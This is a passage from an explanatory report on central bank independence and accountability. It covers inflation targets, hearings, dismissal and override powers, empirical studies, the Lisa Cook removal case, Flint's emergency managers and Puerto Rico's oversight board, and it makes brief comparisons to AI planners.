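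Alesina and Andrea Stella objected that this is not a compromise, because a bank that can choose only the means is not independent, "at least for what really matters".

Central bankers have more influence over goals than the definition suggests. In the oil crisis above, one banker accepts 1 point of extra inflation to protect jobs and the other accepts less than 0.3. Both could truthfully say they were bringing inflation back to 2 per cent, though the first would do it more slowly. The target leaves them to make the value judgement about how much unemployment is worth enduring to get there sooner.

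### Letters, hearings and votes

Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The government defines price stability each year. The Chancellor confirmed the 2 per cent inflation target again in October 2026, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026).

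If inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why inflation missed, what the Bank is doing about it and how long the return to target should take. Because the trigger is fixed, the Governor cannot decide that such a miss needs no explanation. In 1998, the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be that far from target 40 to 60 per cent of the time. But the first letter took ten years to arrive, according to Bank evidence reported in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Letters have since become much more common. Inflation was 3.1 per cent in August 2026, just high enough to require a letter, and the Bank published another exchange of letters in September.

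Hearings let elected representatives ask their own questions instead of relying on what the Governor chooses to write in a letter. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons regularly questions the people who set British interest rates. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to committees of both houses of Congress twice a year, and the president of the European Central Bank usually appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. In New Zealand, the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* requires the bank to report the reasons for its approach at least four times a year, and each report goes to the House of Representatives. At least every five years, the bank must also assess how well its monetary policy has worked.

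Representatives can ask better questions if they know how each policymaker voted. A committee of nine sets Britain's interest rate, and the Bank of England publishes its minutes and each member's vote. If two members wanted to raise rates a year before the others agreed, MPs can ask the majority why they disagreed. The European Central Bank publishes an account of each discussion but no individual votes. Its council includes the heads of the national central banks, who might come under pressure at home to vote in their own country's interest. Keeping the votes secret protects them from that pressure, but it also prevents the European Parliament from finding out who made a mistake.

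In Britain and New Zealand, a Treasury official may attend the rate-setting meetings and speak, but not vote. The government therefore hears the arguments before the public does, and can tell the committee about its tax and spending plans.

### Appointment, dismissal and audit

Governments choose most central bankers but cannot replace them all at once. The Chancellor appoints four outside members of the Bank of England's committee, each for three years. New Zealand's outside members serve up to four years and can have a second term. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve up to 14 years, longer than three presidential terms, while members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed. A long single term removes the main reason to please the government, but people may have to wait years to replace someone who does the job badly.

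Dismissing a central banker is harder still. Schedule 1 of the British Act allows the Bank, with the Chancellor's consent, to remove a Governor who has been absent for more than three months, has gone bankrupt, or is "unable or unfit" to do the job. The Act has almost the same list for outside members of the rate-setting committee. Neither list includes high inflation or a vote that the Chancellor dislikes.

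New Zealand's law comes closer to Walsh's contract because it holds the Governor responsible for results. The government may remove the Governor for inadequate performance, including as chair of the rate-setting committee. It may remove the other members only for breaches of duty, misconduct, repeated absence or obstruction.

Auditors mostly do not review interest-rate decisions. American law lets the Government Accountability Office examine the Federal Reserve's operations but not its decisions on monetary policy. Britain's National Audit Office can study whether the Bank of England spends its money well, but not whether its policy is right. Others sometimes provide this scrutiny. New Zealand's Treasury monitors the central bank and receives a quarterly report, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. In 2024, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's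 forecasting at its request and made 12 recommendations, all of which the Bank accepted.

### When the government can overrule the bank

An override is a legal power that lets elected authorities set aside a delegated body's decision or suspend its independence. Section 19 of the British Act allows the Treasury, after consulting the Governor, to give the Bank directions on monetary policy by order. The Treasury must be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require the directions. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. While it is in force, the Bank's usual objectives do not apply.

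New Zealand's government can order the central bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to 12 months, even when there is no emergency. It can renew the order for up to a year at a time. It must publish the order, and the House of Representatives can cancel it.

A British override ends unless Parliament acts to support it, while New Zealand's continues unless the House acts to stop it or the government lets it expire. Britain's Treasury could also dictate the interest rate, whereas New Zealand's government can change only the objective, and the committee would still decide what rate would achieve it. In both countries, ministers who overrule the bank have to do so in public and take responsibility for what follows, which they could avoid by pressuring the Governor in private.

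### Four central banks compared

| | Who sets the goal | Who can dismiss its leaders | Who can override it | Who can change the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal Reserve** | Congress sets employment and price goals; the Fed chose the 2 per cent target | The president, for cause | Nobody, without a new law | Congress, with the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses |
| **Bank of England** | Parliament sets the objectives; the Chancellor sets the target | The Bank, with the Chancellor's consent, on listed grounds | The Treasury, with Parliament's approval | Parliament, by simple majority |
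| **European Central Bank** | EU treaty sets price stability; the bank chose the 2 per cent target | The EU's Court of Justice, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies | Nobody | All member states, by amending the treaty |
| **Reserve Bank of New Zealand** | Parliament sets the objective; the finance minister sets the target | The government, for just cause | The government, unless the House cancels the order | Parliament, by simple majority |

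The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank have some goal independence, because they chose their own numerical inflation targets. The British government sets the Bank of England's target and revisits it every year, an arrangement the Bank told MPs is unusual. In many countries, the central bank sets the target, alone or with the government, and revisits it perhaps every five years.

The last column matters most when a disagreement lasts. New Zealand elected a new government in October 2023, and by 20 December Parliament had removed employment from the central bank's objectives, leaving only stable prices. Changing the European Central Bank's objectives in the same way would require all 27 member states to agree to a new treaty and ratify it. A dissatisfied majority of Europeans can have the bank's president questioned every three months, but they have no realistic way to change its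 objectives.

American law is less settled on dismissal. Removal "for cause" has usually meant removal for serious misconduct, not for a disagreement about interest rates, but the phrase is open to interpretation. The Supreme Court issued rulings on presidents' power to remove officials in 2026.

### Why this job is easy to check

A central bank that only sets interest rates has one main instrument, and everyone can see how the bank uses it. Its target is an inflation rate, which a separate statistics office measures and publishes every month. A change in rates has most of its effect on inflation within about two years, so the people who made the decision are usually still in office to explain it.

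A missed target does not prove that a central bank made a mistake. The Bank of England had raised its interest rate only twice by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and raised it to 5.25 per cent by August 2023. It told MPs that trying to offset an energy shock at once could cause "undesirable volatility in output" while doing little about the cause of the higher prices. That is reasonable, but a bank that had simply acted too late could make the same argument.

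Comparing a central bank with others who had the same information can help distinguish bad luck from bad judgement. The Bernanke review found that the committee had forecast about as well as other central banks and private British forecasters, though they could all have made the same error. A planner for a whole economy would have fewer rivals for comparison, a problem that Gmeiner and Harper recognised in their test for AI planning.

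A body that decided which firms got loans would be harder to judge. It would make thousands of decisions, each with its own losers, and no monthly figure would show whether it had chosen well. Central banks moved partly toward this role after the 2008 financial crisis. With short-term rates near zero, they created money to buy government bonds and other assets, a policy called quantitative easing. They also lent on a huge scale to keep banks and markets working.

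These policies affect who gains and who loses much more than an ordinary change in interest rates does. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that even ordinary monetary policy was never purely technical, because no single policy is best for everyone.

### The case for a narrow mandate

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the Federal Reserve can have its independence or its wider role, but not both. In *Does the US Need an Independent Fed?*, a Chicago Booth essay based on a talk he gave in October 2025, he argues that an agency that can print money must have a narrow mandate and limited tools as well as people to answer to. When the Fed bought mortgage-backed securities, it steered credit towards housing. When it rescued financial firms, it moved money from taxpayers to people who had borrowed too much. He thinks elected politicians should make such choices.

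Cochrane also finds the usual argument for independence weaker than economists suppose. Governments are tempted to break their promises about taxes on investment too, yet nobody proposes an independent treasury. As Rogoff argued, independence also doesn't help if the central bankers want what the government wants. By Cochrane's account, the Fed willingly created money in 2020 to buy $5 trillion of new government debt and kept rates low for a year, and inflation followed.

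Government debt makes the problem worse. If a country's debt equals a year's national income, each percentage point increase in the real interest rate eventually adds 1 per cent of national income to the deficit, so decisions about rates are also decisions about the budget. Cochrane wants Congress to give the Fed a stronger mandate against inflation and to bar it from intervening in a crisis unless Congress openly suspends the rules.

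This is not a case for presidential control. The newsletter thetwocents, in *Central Bank Independence*, lists Cochrane among the signatories of a brief that told the Supreme Court in September 2025 that a president cannot remove Fed governors at will. Willem Buiter had already complained in 2016 that central banks had become more powerful without becoming more accountable, a charge that de Haan and Eijffinger (2017) quote in *Central bank independence under threat?*

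Bernanke defends the wider tools by arguing that bond purchases affect growth and inflation in much the same way as lower rates, so the same reasons for independence apply. They may apply more strongly, because a government that controlled the purchases could make the bank finance its debt. This is a good defence of buying government bonds, but it doesn't cover choosing which firms to rescue. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, argued that a central bank should not make that choice alone. American law now requires the Treasury Secretary to approve the Fed's emergency lending, which is a modest version of what Cochrane wants.

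Europe's experience suggests that a central bank's narrow mandate may not stay narrow. The European Central Bank has a narrow mandate, strong independence and a treaty ban on financing governments. In *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, Luis Garicano (2026) argues that the bank's role has still grown, as emergency tools became permanent and anything that affected inflation, including the climate, could become part of its job.

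Governments also give central banks extra tasks. In October 2026, the British finance ministry told the Bank of England's financial stability committee, which does not set interest rates, to "target improving access to home ownership" without endangering stability (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026). Each such request may be sensible, but a committee with several aims can usually point to one it has met when it misses others.

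Cochrane's remedy also depends on a legislature that can act within days. On 29 September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan, and share prices plunged. The House passed a revised version four days later. Cochrane could say that elected politicians did eventually take responsibility. His critics could reply that the Fed had kept the system from collapsing in the meantime by using powers he would restrict.

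## Does central-bank accountability work in practice?

Central bank laws are meant to keep inflation low by making the bank independent, and to let somebody correct the bank if it fails. Economists have used data from more than 150 countries to test whether independent banks do keep inflation low. The surge in prices across much of the world from 2021 was a hard test of whether anyone can correct a bank, and so was an American president's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Reserve's board.

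### What independence does to inflation

In 1993, Alesina and Summers compared countries using only one average inflation rate and one independence score for each, so they could not rule out Posen's explanation that a dislike of inflation had produced both low inflation and independent central banks. More recent studies track inflation within countries before and after changes to their central-bank laws.

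In *Long run inflation* (2025), Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli used an index that scores the central bank laws of 155 countries from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). A law scores higher if, for example, it restricts the bank's lending to the government. They counted 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it between 1972 and 2023.

They estimated the effect on inflation in 134 of these countries. A reform does more over ten years than in its first year because inflation is persistent, with about 65 per cent of a change carrying over into later years. If an advanced economy moves from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index, inflation falls by about 1.2 percentage points in the first year. The new law keeps pushing inflation down each year, so the total effect approaches

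$$\frac{1.2}{1 - 0.65} \approx 3.4$$

These figures use a rescaled inflation rate so that a few very high values don't dominate the results. On the ordinary scale, inflation falls in the long run by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and about 10 percentage points in developing countries, where it started higher.

In the European Central Bank working paper *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque examine how this might happen by measuring how much faster the money supply grew than the real economy. Reforms that increased independence slowed this excess growth, most strongly in democracies, and again took about ten years to have their full effect. This is indirect evidence about inflation because, as the paper notes, the link between money and prices has weakened in recent decades.

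Central-bank independence may also save governments money. *The Credibility Premium* (Alter, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) examines borrowing costs in 40 emerging and developing economies. In normal times, countries that scored 0.1 higher on an independence index paid 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points less interest on five-year debt in their own currency. That gives finance ministers a selfish reason not to interfere with the central bank. But the link faded during global crises, when governments often need to borrow most.

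### Why the estimates may mislead

Romelli (2021) found that countries tend to reform their central banks after periods of high inflation. Suppose a country rewrites its central-bank law when inflation is 30 per cent, and inflation then falls to 10 per cent because an oil crisis has ended. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the fall to the new law.

Athanasopoulos and his colleagues try to avoid this mistake by accounting for inflation in the previous four years. In a separate test, they predict each country's independence from its past level, the laws of neighbouring countries and whether it recently had a loan programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The results are similar. However, the IMF often also asks borrowers to cut their budget deficits, which can lower inflation by itself, so this test may still overstate the effect of independence.

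A law may also do little where nobody can make a ruler obey it. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2008 that reform should help most in countries with moderate limits on their leaders, because leaders with few limits can ignore the law and those already under firm limits probably weren't causing much inflation. This could help reconcile the large effects in developing countries with the stronger effects in democracies, since many developing countries are democracies.

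Some economists doubt that legal independence matters much. A study described in the Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* concludes that it is a poor predictor of stable prices, and recommends that policymakers concentrate on transparency and accountability. The newer evidence makes that conclusion look too strong, but most of it concerns averages over a decade, so it cannot show that a particular bank will resist a particular president.

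### How governments apply pressure

Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* uses reports by analysts who follow each country to measure how often politicians put pressure on central banks. In the version published in 2021, which covers 118 central banks, about 10 per cent faced pressure in an average year. An earlier version found that 39 per cent had faced it at least once since 2010. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the politicians wanted looser monetary policy, as the theory of inflation bias would predict.

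These numbers probably miss some pressure, since analysts may not hear of threats that ministers make in private. Central banks themselves report somewhat more. About 15 per cent of those in a 2025 survey had faced pressure to change policy or had other worries about their independence, according to Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy*.

Governments can also replace the governor. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examines 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. The researchers read news reports to decide why each governor left and why the government chose the successor. They judged 50 of the changes to be politically motivated. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. Governors who left in politically motivated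 changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

After a government announced a politically motivated change of central bank governor, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. When the new governor favoured unconventional policies, forecasters also raised their long-term inflation expectations by 0.5 to 1 percentage point over two years, but they did not expect faster long-term growth. Countries with strong central bank laws replaced governors for political reasons about as often as countries with weak ones.

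A government could defend the temporary growth as democratic, saying that voters wanted jobs and that it removed an official who stood in the way. But much of the harm would fall on later governments and on savers who had trusted the old target. It is also hard to tell how much of the inflation the new governor caused, because governments may replace governors when they already expect trouble. The researchers allowed for earlier economic trends but could not observe everything a finance minister knew.

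Populist governments claim to speak for the people against a selfish elite, so unelected central bankers are an obvious target. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan followed about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populism rose within a country, the central bank's legal independence tended to fall, by about 5 percentage points on one index and 12 on another. But populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early.

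Populists may not need to dismiss central-bank governors to get their way. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to search more than 9,000 analyst reports for signs that politicians were publicly pressuring central banks. Populists applied pressure more often than other politicians, unless financial markets held them back, and were more likely to get the interest rates they wanted. Governors who give in keep their jobs, so a count of dismissals would miss this kind of influence.

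### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Central bankers can also fail without political interference. In December 2020, the median forecast among Federal Reserve policymakers was for prices to rise by 1.8 per cent in 2021, but they rose by more than 5 per cent. In May 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 2.5 per cent, but it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. In December 2021, the European Central Bank's staff forecast inflation of 3.2 per cent for 2022, but it was 8.4 per cent.

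Nobody could have expected central banks to predict the invasion of Ukraine, and much of the inflation came from events that interest rates do not control. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that expensive energy and food, and shortages of goods such as cars, caused most of the early surge in the United States. An overheated jobs market mattered more later. Critics can fairly blame the banks for acting too late once inflation had started to spread, but not for causing all of it.

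Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and found outdated software, which staff kept going with makeshift repairs, and an economic model with serious shortcomings. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and stop using its "fan charts", which showed the range of likely outcomes as widening bands. The review was useful, but it dealt with the Bank's methods and did not try to decide which committee members had done their jobs badly.

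In 2023, a committee of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected second chamber, published *Making an independent Bank of England work better*. The committee supported the Bank's independence but worried that the Bank's officials thought too much alike. It also found that Parliament's scrutiny had not kept up with the Bank's growing powers, and proposed that Parliament review the Bank's performance every five years.

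Both inquiries served the purpose Bovens calls learning, but they depended on outsiders being able to compare published forecasts with official inflation rates. If the Bank had kept its forecasts secret, Bernanke would have had much less to review.

### What hearings achieve

Of the banks in Central Banking's survey, 77.8 per cent said that their leaders regularly explain decisions to an outside body. This figure doesn't measure how good that body's questions are.

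Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey has studied transcripts of legislative hearings with central bankers. Her book *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013) says that members of Congress often used their time with the Fed chair to discuss other matters, such as the federal budget. In *Deliberative Accountability in Parliamentary Committees* (2022), she found that British hearings with central bankers were less partisan than hearings about the budget, and more of a genuine exchange. Committee members may ask better questions when their own party's record is not at stake.

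Hearings can also encourage a bank to admit a mistake. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee in May 2023 that the Bank had big lessons to learn. Two months later, the Bank announced Bernanke's review. The hearing was probably only one of several reasons for the review, since newspapers and politicians had criticised the forecasts for more than a year.

Even if the committee had found Bailey's answers unconvincing, it could not have changed the interest rate. The European Parliament is in an even weaker position because it cannot amend the law that governs the European Central Bank. *Maastricht Overcome* (Högenauer and Mendes, 2025) describes a growing disconnect between the bank's power and its independence. As the bank takes on more tasks, the same hearings have to cover more decisions.

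### Who paid for the mistakes

Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that accountability should include the ability to sanction a central bank that misses the objectives in its mandate. They complain that people often treat accountability as only transparency. Their view is close to Bovens's, that an accountable actor must face possible consequences. Such consequences are rare in practice, as the years after 2021 show.

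In May 2022, with American inflation above 8 per cent, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as chair of the Federal Reserve by 80 votes to 19. Bailey and Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, also kept their jobs. Their supporters could reasonably argue that inflation later fell a long way without the deep recession many economists had predicted, and that dismissing experienced officials during a crisis would have made things worse.

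Australia came closer to a sanction. Philip Lowe, the governor of its central bank, said repeatedly in 2021 that interest rates were unlikely to rise before 2024. Many people took out mortgages on that understanding, but the bank began raising rates in May 2022. Lowe later apologised to those borrowers. In July 2023, the government decided not to extend his seven-year term, although his two predecessors had each served ten years. It also gave interest-rate decisions to a separate board with more outside experts, as an independent review had advised.

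In 2023, the parties that had won New Zealand's election removed the central bank's employment objective because they thought it had distracted the bank from inflation. The governments of New Zealand and Australia both responded to poor results by changing their central banks rather than taking control of interest rates.

Inflation hurt elected politicians more than central bankers. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times calculated that every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country in 2024 lost vote share, which had not happened before in almost 120 years of records. Inflation was only one of voters' complaints, but some voters probably punished governments for decisions those governments had handed to central banks. A government could see this as a reason to take the power back, since it gets the blame either way.

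It is difficult to design a fair punishment for missing a target, because bad luck can look like bad judgement. Suppose half of all governors are good and half are poor. Inflation misses its target in 3 years out of 10 under a good governor and in 6 years out of 10 under a poor one. After one miss, the chance that the governor is poor is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

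If a government dismissed every governor who missed the target once, a third of those it dismissed would therefore be good ones. After two misses in a row, the chance that the governor is poor rises to 80 per cent. But that calculation treats the two years as separate evidence. If one energy crisis lasted both years, it would have made the target harder to hit for good and poor governors alike, and the second miss would reveal little more about the governor.

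A parliament that wants to penalise a central bank for missing its target needs someone to judge why the bank missed it. New Zealand's law requires such a judgement because it lets the government remove a governor for inadequate performance. The risk is that a government will call a governor's performance inadequate because it wants lower interest rates.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The United States faced that risk in August 2025. Bill Pulte, the head of the federal agency that oversees housing finance, accused Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before joining the Fed, Cook had declared homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her main residence, which can get a borrower a cheaper loan. President Donald Trump announced that month that he was firing her, the first time a president had tried to remove a Fed governor in the central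 bank's 111-year history.

Cook denied the accusation and sued. Her lawyer said the Georgia document contained an isolated mistake, and that Cook had told the same lender weeks earlier that the flat was a vacation home. Cook said Trump had invented a pretext because she would not give in to political pressure over interest rates. Trump had been demanding lower rates for months, and the day after announcing the dismissal he said his appointees would soon have a majority on the board. These events gave people reason to doubt that the mortgage was Trump's only motive, but they don't establish whether the accusation is true.

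A federal court let Cook stay in office while the case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order. The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, the same day it decided a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

In 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and a colleague from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 law allowed a president to remove FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told the two that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could do this and overturned a 1935 precedent, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules,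 investigates companies and imposes penalties, and that because the Constitution gives this power to the president, the president must be able to remove the people who use it.

A serious argument about accountability supports the ruling. Voters elect the president but not the members of the FTC, so if the president can dismiss the members, voters know whom to blame for what the FTC does. In Bovens's terms, the ruling restores a missing link in the chain between voters and officials. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that it could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression". Sherman (2026) explains in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that the ruling's logic extends to bodies that deal with labour disputes and dangerous products. Officials whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to investigate the president's friends, and voters would have trouble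 finding out that they had held back.

In *Trump v. Cook*, the court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception. By five votes to four, it refused to let Trump remove Cook while her case continued. Roberts wrote that the government's position would turn protection from dismissal into "little more than at-will employment". Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before any dismissal, but not to a full trial. The court did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify dismissing her.

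The majority held that the Fed belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, and pointed to a long national tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. This distinction can be challenged, because the Fed also writes rules for banks and fines those that break them. The ruling was also only interim, and one changed vote would have reversed it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, added that only Congress could abolish the protection.

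Trump soon began a second attempt to remove Cook. Roberts had noted that nothing prevented one if she received proper notice, and in early August the White House wrote to her that Trump was considering removing her. The letter mostly repeated the earlier accusations and gave her until 26 August to respond, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The government was also appealing the lower court's decision in her favour, and her lawyer promised to challenge any new dismissal.

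The legal fight may affect the Fed even if Cook wins. Schnabel (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's board, noted in the speech *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that Powell had used his final press conference as chair to warn of "legal attacks" on the Fed. Other governors now know that a vote the president dislikes could draw public attention to their old mortgage papers and leave them with a year or more of litigation.

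### The same power in different hands

The power to dismiss officials lets the public remove those who do their job badly, but it also lets a government remove good officials who stand in its way. In his *Cook* opinion, Roberts tries to separate these uses by asking whether the stated reason really shows that the official is unfit, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. The test is sensible, but it requires a judge to infer the president's motives, which can be mixed.

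Bolhuis and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They did not count a change of governor as political if a personal scandal caused it. This rule works when the scandal embarrasses the government, but not so well when a government official uncovers the scandal after the president has spent months demanding lower rates.

Events after a governor leaves can be better evidence of the government's motive for the change. Australia replaced Lowe with his deputy, Michele Bullock, and the central bank raised interest rates again within two months of her taking over, which suggests the government had not replaced him to get lower rates. In March 2021, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank had raised its main rate from 17 to 19 per cent. Ağbal had been in the job for four months. The next governor began cutting rates that September,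 and inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. High energy prices contributed, but inflation in most of Europe was far lower.

The Australian government had waited for a fixed term to end, after an independent review and a public argument about the bank's mistakes, whereas Erdoğan could act overnight by decree. A fixed term that the government must respect prevents a dismissal in response to a single vote. Requiring a legislature's consent to a dismissal, or a published assessment by people the government did not choose, would offer similar protection.

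An AI manager would need the same kind of protection from dismissal as central bankers. If ministers could replace it overnight for doing badly, they could also replace it for refusing to start a boom before an election. Even a benevolent AI could not prevent this, because the ministers would choose its successor.

Even strong protection against removal leaves a gap in accountability. Trump's stated case against Cook concerned two mortgage documents from before she joined the Fed, not her record on inflation. American law might eventually allow her removal over those documents, but probably not over a poor judgement about interest rates, even though such a judgement can cause many people to lose their jobs or savings.

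## What happened when experts or software were given wider powers?

A body that runs a city's budget, or decides who has been overpaid unemployment benefit, has no measure of its performance comparable to the inflation figure used to judge a central bank. The people affected by a wrong decision are usually best placed to spot it.

### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators or auditors inspect a sample of the agency's work. With "fire alarms", the legislature gives people ways to complain, appeal or sue, and steps in when somebody does. Fire alarms take much less of the legislature's time and effort, and a Congress that relies on them may still control an agency it rarely inspects.

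Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 100 of them badly wrong. An auditor who checks 200 decisions at random has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. But if each of the 100 victims has a 5 per cent chance of complaining, the chance that at least one will complain is more than 99 per cent.

Victims can complain only if they notice the harm, and a complaint achieves little unless somebody believes it. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise alarms have a stake in the outcome, so legislators have reason to doubt them. An organised industry has experts who understand what an agency is doing and a reputation that makes its warnings credible, whereas unorganised people must spend their own time and money to find out what is happening to them.

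Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe two more weaknesses. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when it wrongly grants them one. And legislators may stop listening to people who complain too often.

Active oversight by Congress can still be worth the effort. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, examined about 14,000 failings at American agencies and found that those Congress held hearings on were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur. Some of that difference may be because Congress chooses problems that are easier to fix.

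### Michigan's emergency managers

Michigan put single officials in charge of cities that were running out of money. Under a law passed in December 2012, an emergency manager took over the powers of the mayor and the council. The manager could rewrite the budget, cancel union contracts and, with the state treasurer's approval, sell public property. Voters had rejected an earlier version of the law a month before. The legislature attached spending to the new law, which protected it from another referendum.

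The governor could dismiss a manager at any time. A city council could do so by a two-thirds vote, but only after the manager had served 18 months. Flint had four managers between December 2011 and April 2015, and none of them served 18 months in a row, so its council could never dismiss one.

Defenders of the law could fairly say that elected governments had already failed. In March 2013, a federal jury convicted Detroit's former mayor, Kwame Kilpatrick, of corruption, and the governor appointed Kevyn Orr as the city's emergency manager. Orr took Detroit into bankruptcy with debts of about $18 billion. The city left bankruptcy in December 2014 owing about $7 billion less, and it regained an investment-grade credit rating in 2024. But a federal judge had to approve Orr's plan, and the state and private donors contributed roughly $800 million to limit pension cuts and save the city's art collection.

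In Flint, a city of about 100,000 people, the managers' best-known decision was to change the water supply. In April 2014, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River, which would save about $5 million before a new pipeline was ready. The treatment plant did not add the chemicals that stop old pipes from corroding, and lead dissolved into the drinking water. The council had voted to join the new pipeline, but the managers decided to use the river, according to official task force findings listed by Michigan Public (2016).

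Residents complained about the water within weeks. That October, General Motors stopped using it at an engine plant because it was corroding metal parts, and arranged another supply, which residents could not do. In March 2015, the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. The manager at the time, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible" and refused to switch back. A month later, the state lent Flint $7 million on condition that the city not return to Detroit's water without state permission.

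The task force found that two state departments had "stubbornly worked to discredit and dismiss" warnings about the water, Bridge Michigan reported. Outsiders eventually proved them wrong. LeeAnne Walters, a resident, had her water tested, and engineers from Virginia Tech then tested the water in hundreds of other homes. A paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, used hospital records to show that the share of young children with raised lead levels had doubled, from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015. At least 12 people had died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that researchers linked to the river water.

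The task force held the state's environmental regulator mainly responsible. This partly supports the managers' defenders, since an elected council could have received the same bad advice. But Flint's council would have acted on the complaints almost seven months sooner. The task force also said the emergency manager law had removed checks and balances, and it asked the governor to find alternatives that would keep elected officials more involved, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Task Force Slams Flint Crisis, Demands Review Of Emergency Manager Law*.

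Few people suffered personal consequences, and nobody went to prison. The task force held Governor Rick Snyder ultimately accountable for the managers, but voters could not remove him because a two-term limit already prevented him from running again. The state paid $600 million towards a settlement with residents. Prosecutors charged Snyder and two of the managers, among others, but those cases failed after Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that prosecutors had used an unlawful procedure.

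### Puerto Rico's oversight board

Congress created a financial oversight board for Puerto Rico in June 2016, when the American territory could not repay debts of more than $70 billion. The president appoints its seven members, six of them normally from lists written by congressional leaders. The governor submits budgets to the board, which can demand changes or write its own. The board can also block laws that conflict with its financial plans. The president may dismiss members only "for cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempted Dismissals of Members of Puerto Rico’s Financial Oversight and Management Board* (2026).

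Residents of Puerto Rico cannot vote for president, and their one representative in Congress cannot vote on the passage of laws. The board therefore answers to politicians whom the people living under its budgets did not elect. The law dissolves the board only after the board itself certifies that Puerto Rico has balanced its budget for four years in a row and can borrow at reasonable rates.

The main achievement of Puerto Rico's unelected fiscal board is a debt settlement that took effect in March 2022 and cut the central government's debt by about 80 per cent, to about $7.4 billion. Elected governments had borrowed for years to cover their deficits, but they had no legal way to make creditors accept less, because American bankruptcy law excluded Puerto Rico. A 2016 law created both the board and a process like bankruptcy, so it is hard to tell how much of the debt reduction required an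 unelected board.

Creditors have been the most effective at challenging the board, because they can afford long lawsuits. In November 2024, a federal appeals court largely sided with lenders to Puerto Rico's electricity company, who claim about $12 billion. The board's recent offers were worth $2.6 billion. The case began in 2017 and was still unresolved in January 2026. Journalists have had less success. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that a Puerto Rican news organisation could not use a federal court to make the board release documents.

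In August 2025, President Trump sent dismissal notices to six of the board's seven members without giving a reason. White House officials called the board inefficient, and critics had complained about its spending on consultants and lawyers. Three members sued. On 3 October, a judge ruled that the president had not given cause and temporarily blocked their removal, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Court Says Firing of Puerto Rico Oversight Members Was Unlawful* (2025). The administration had sent its reasons in September, but the judge held that this was too late.

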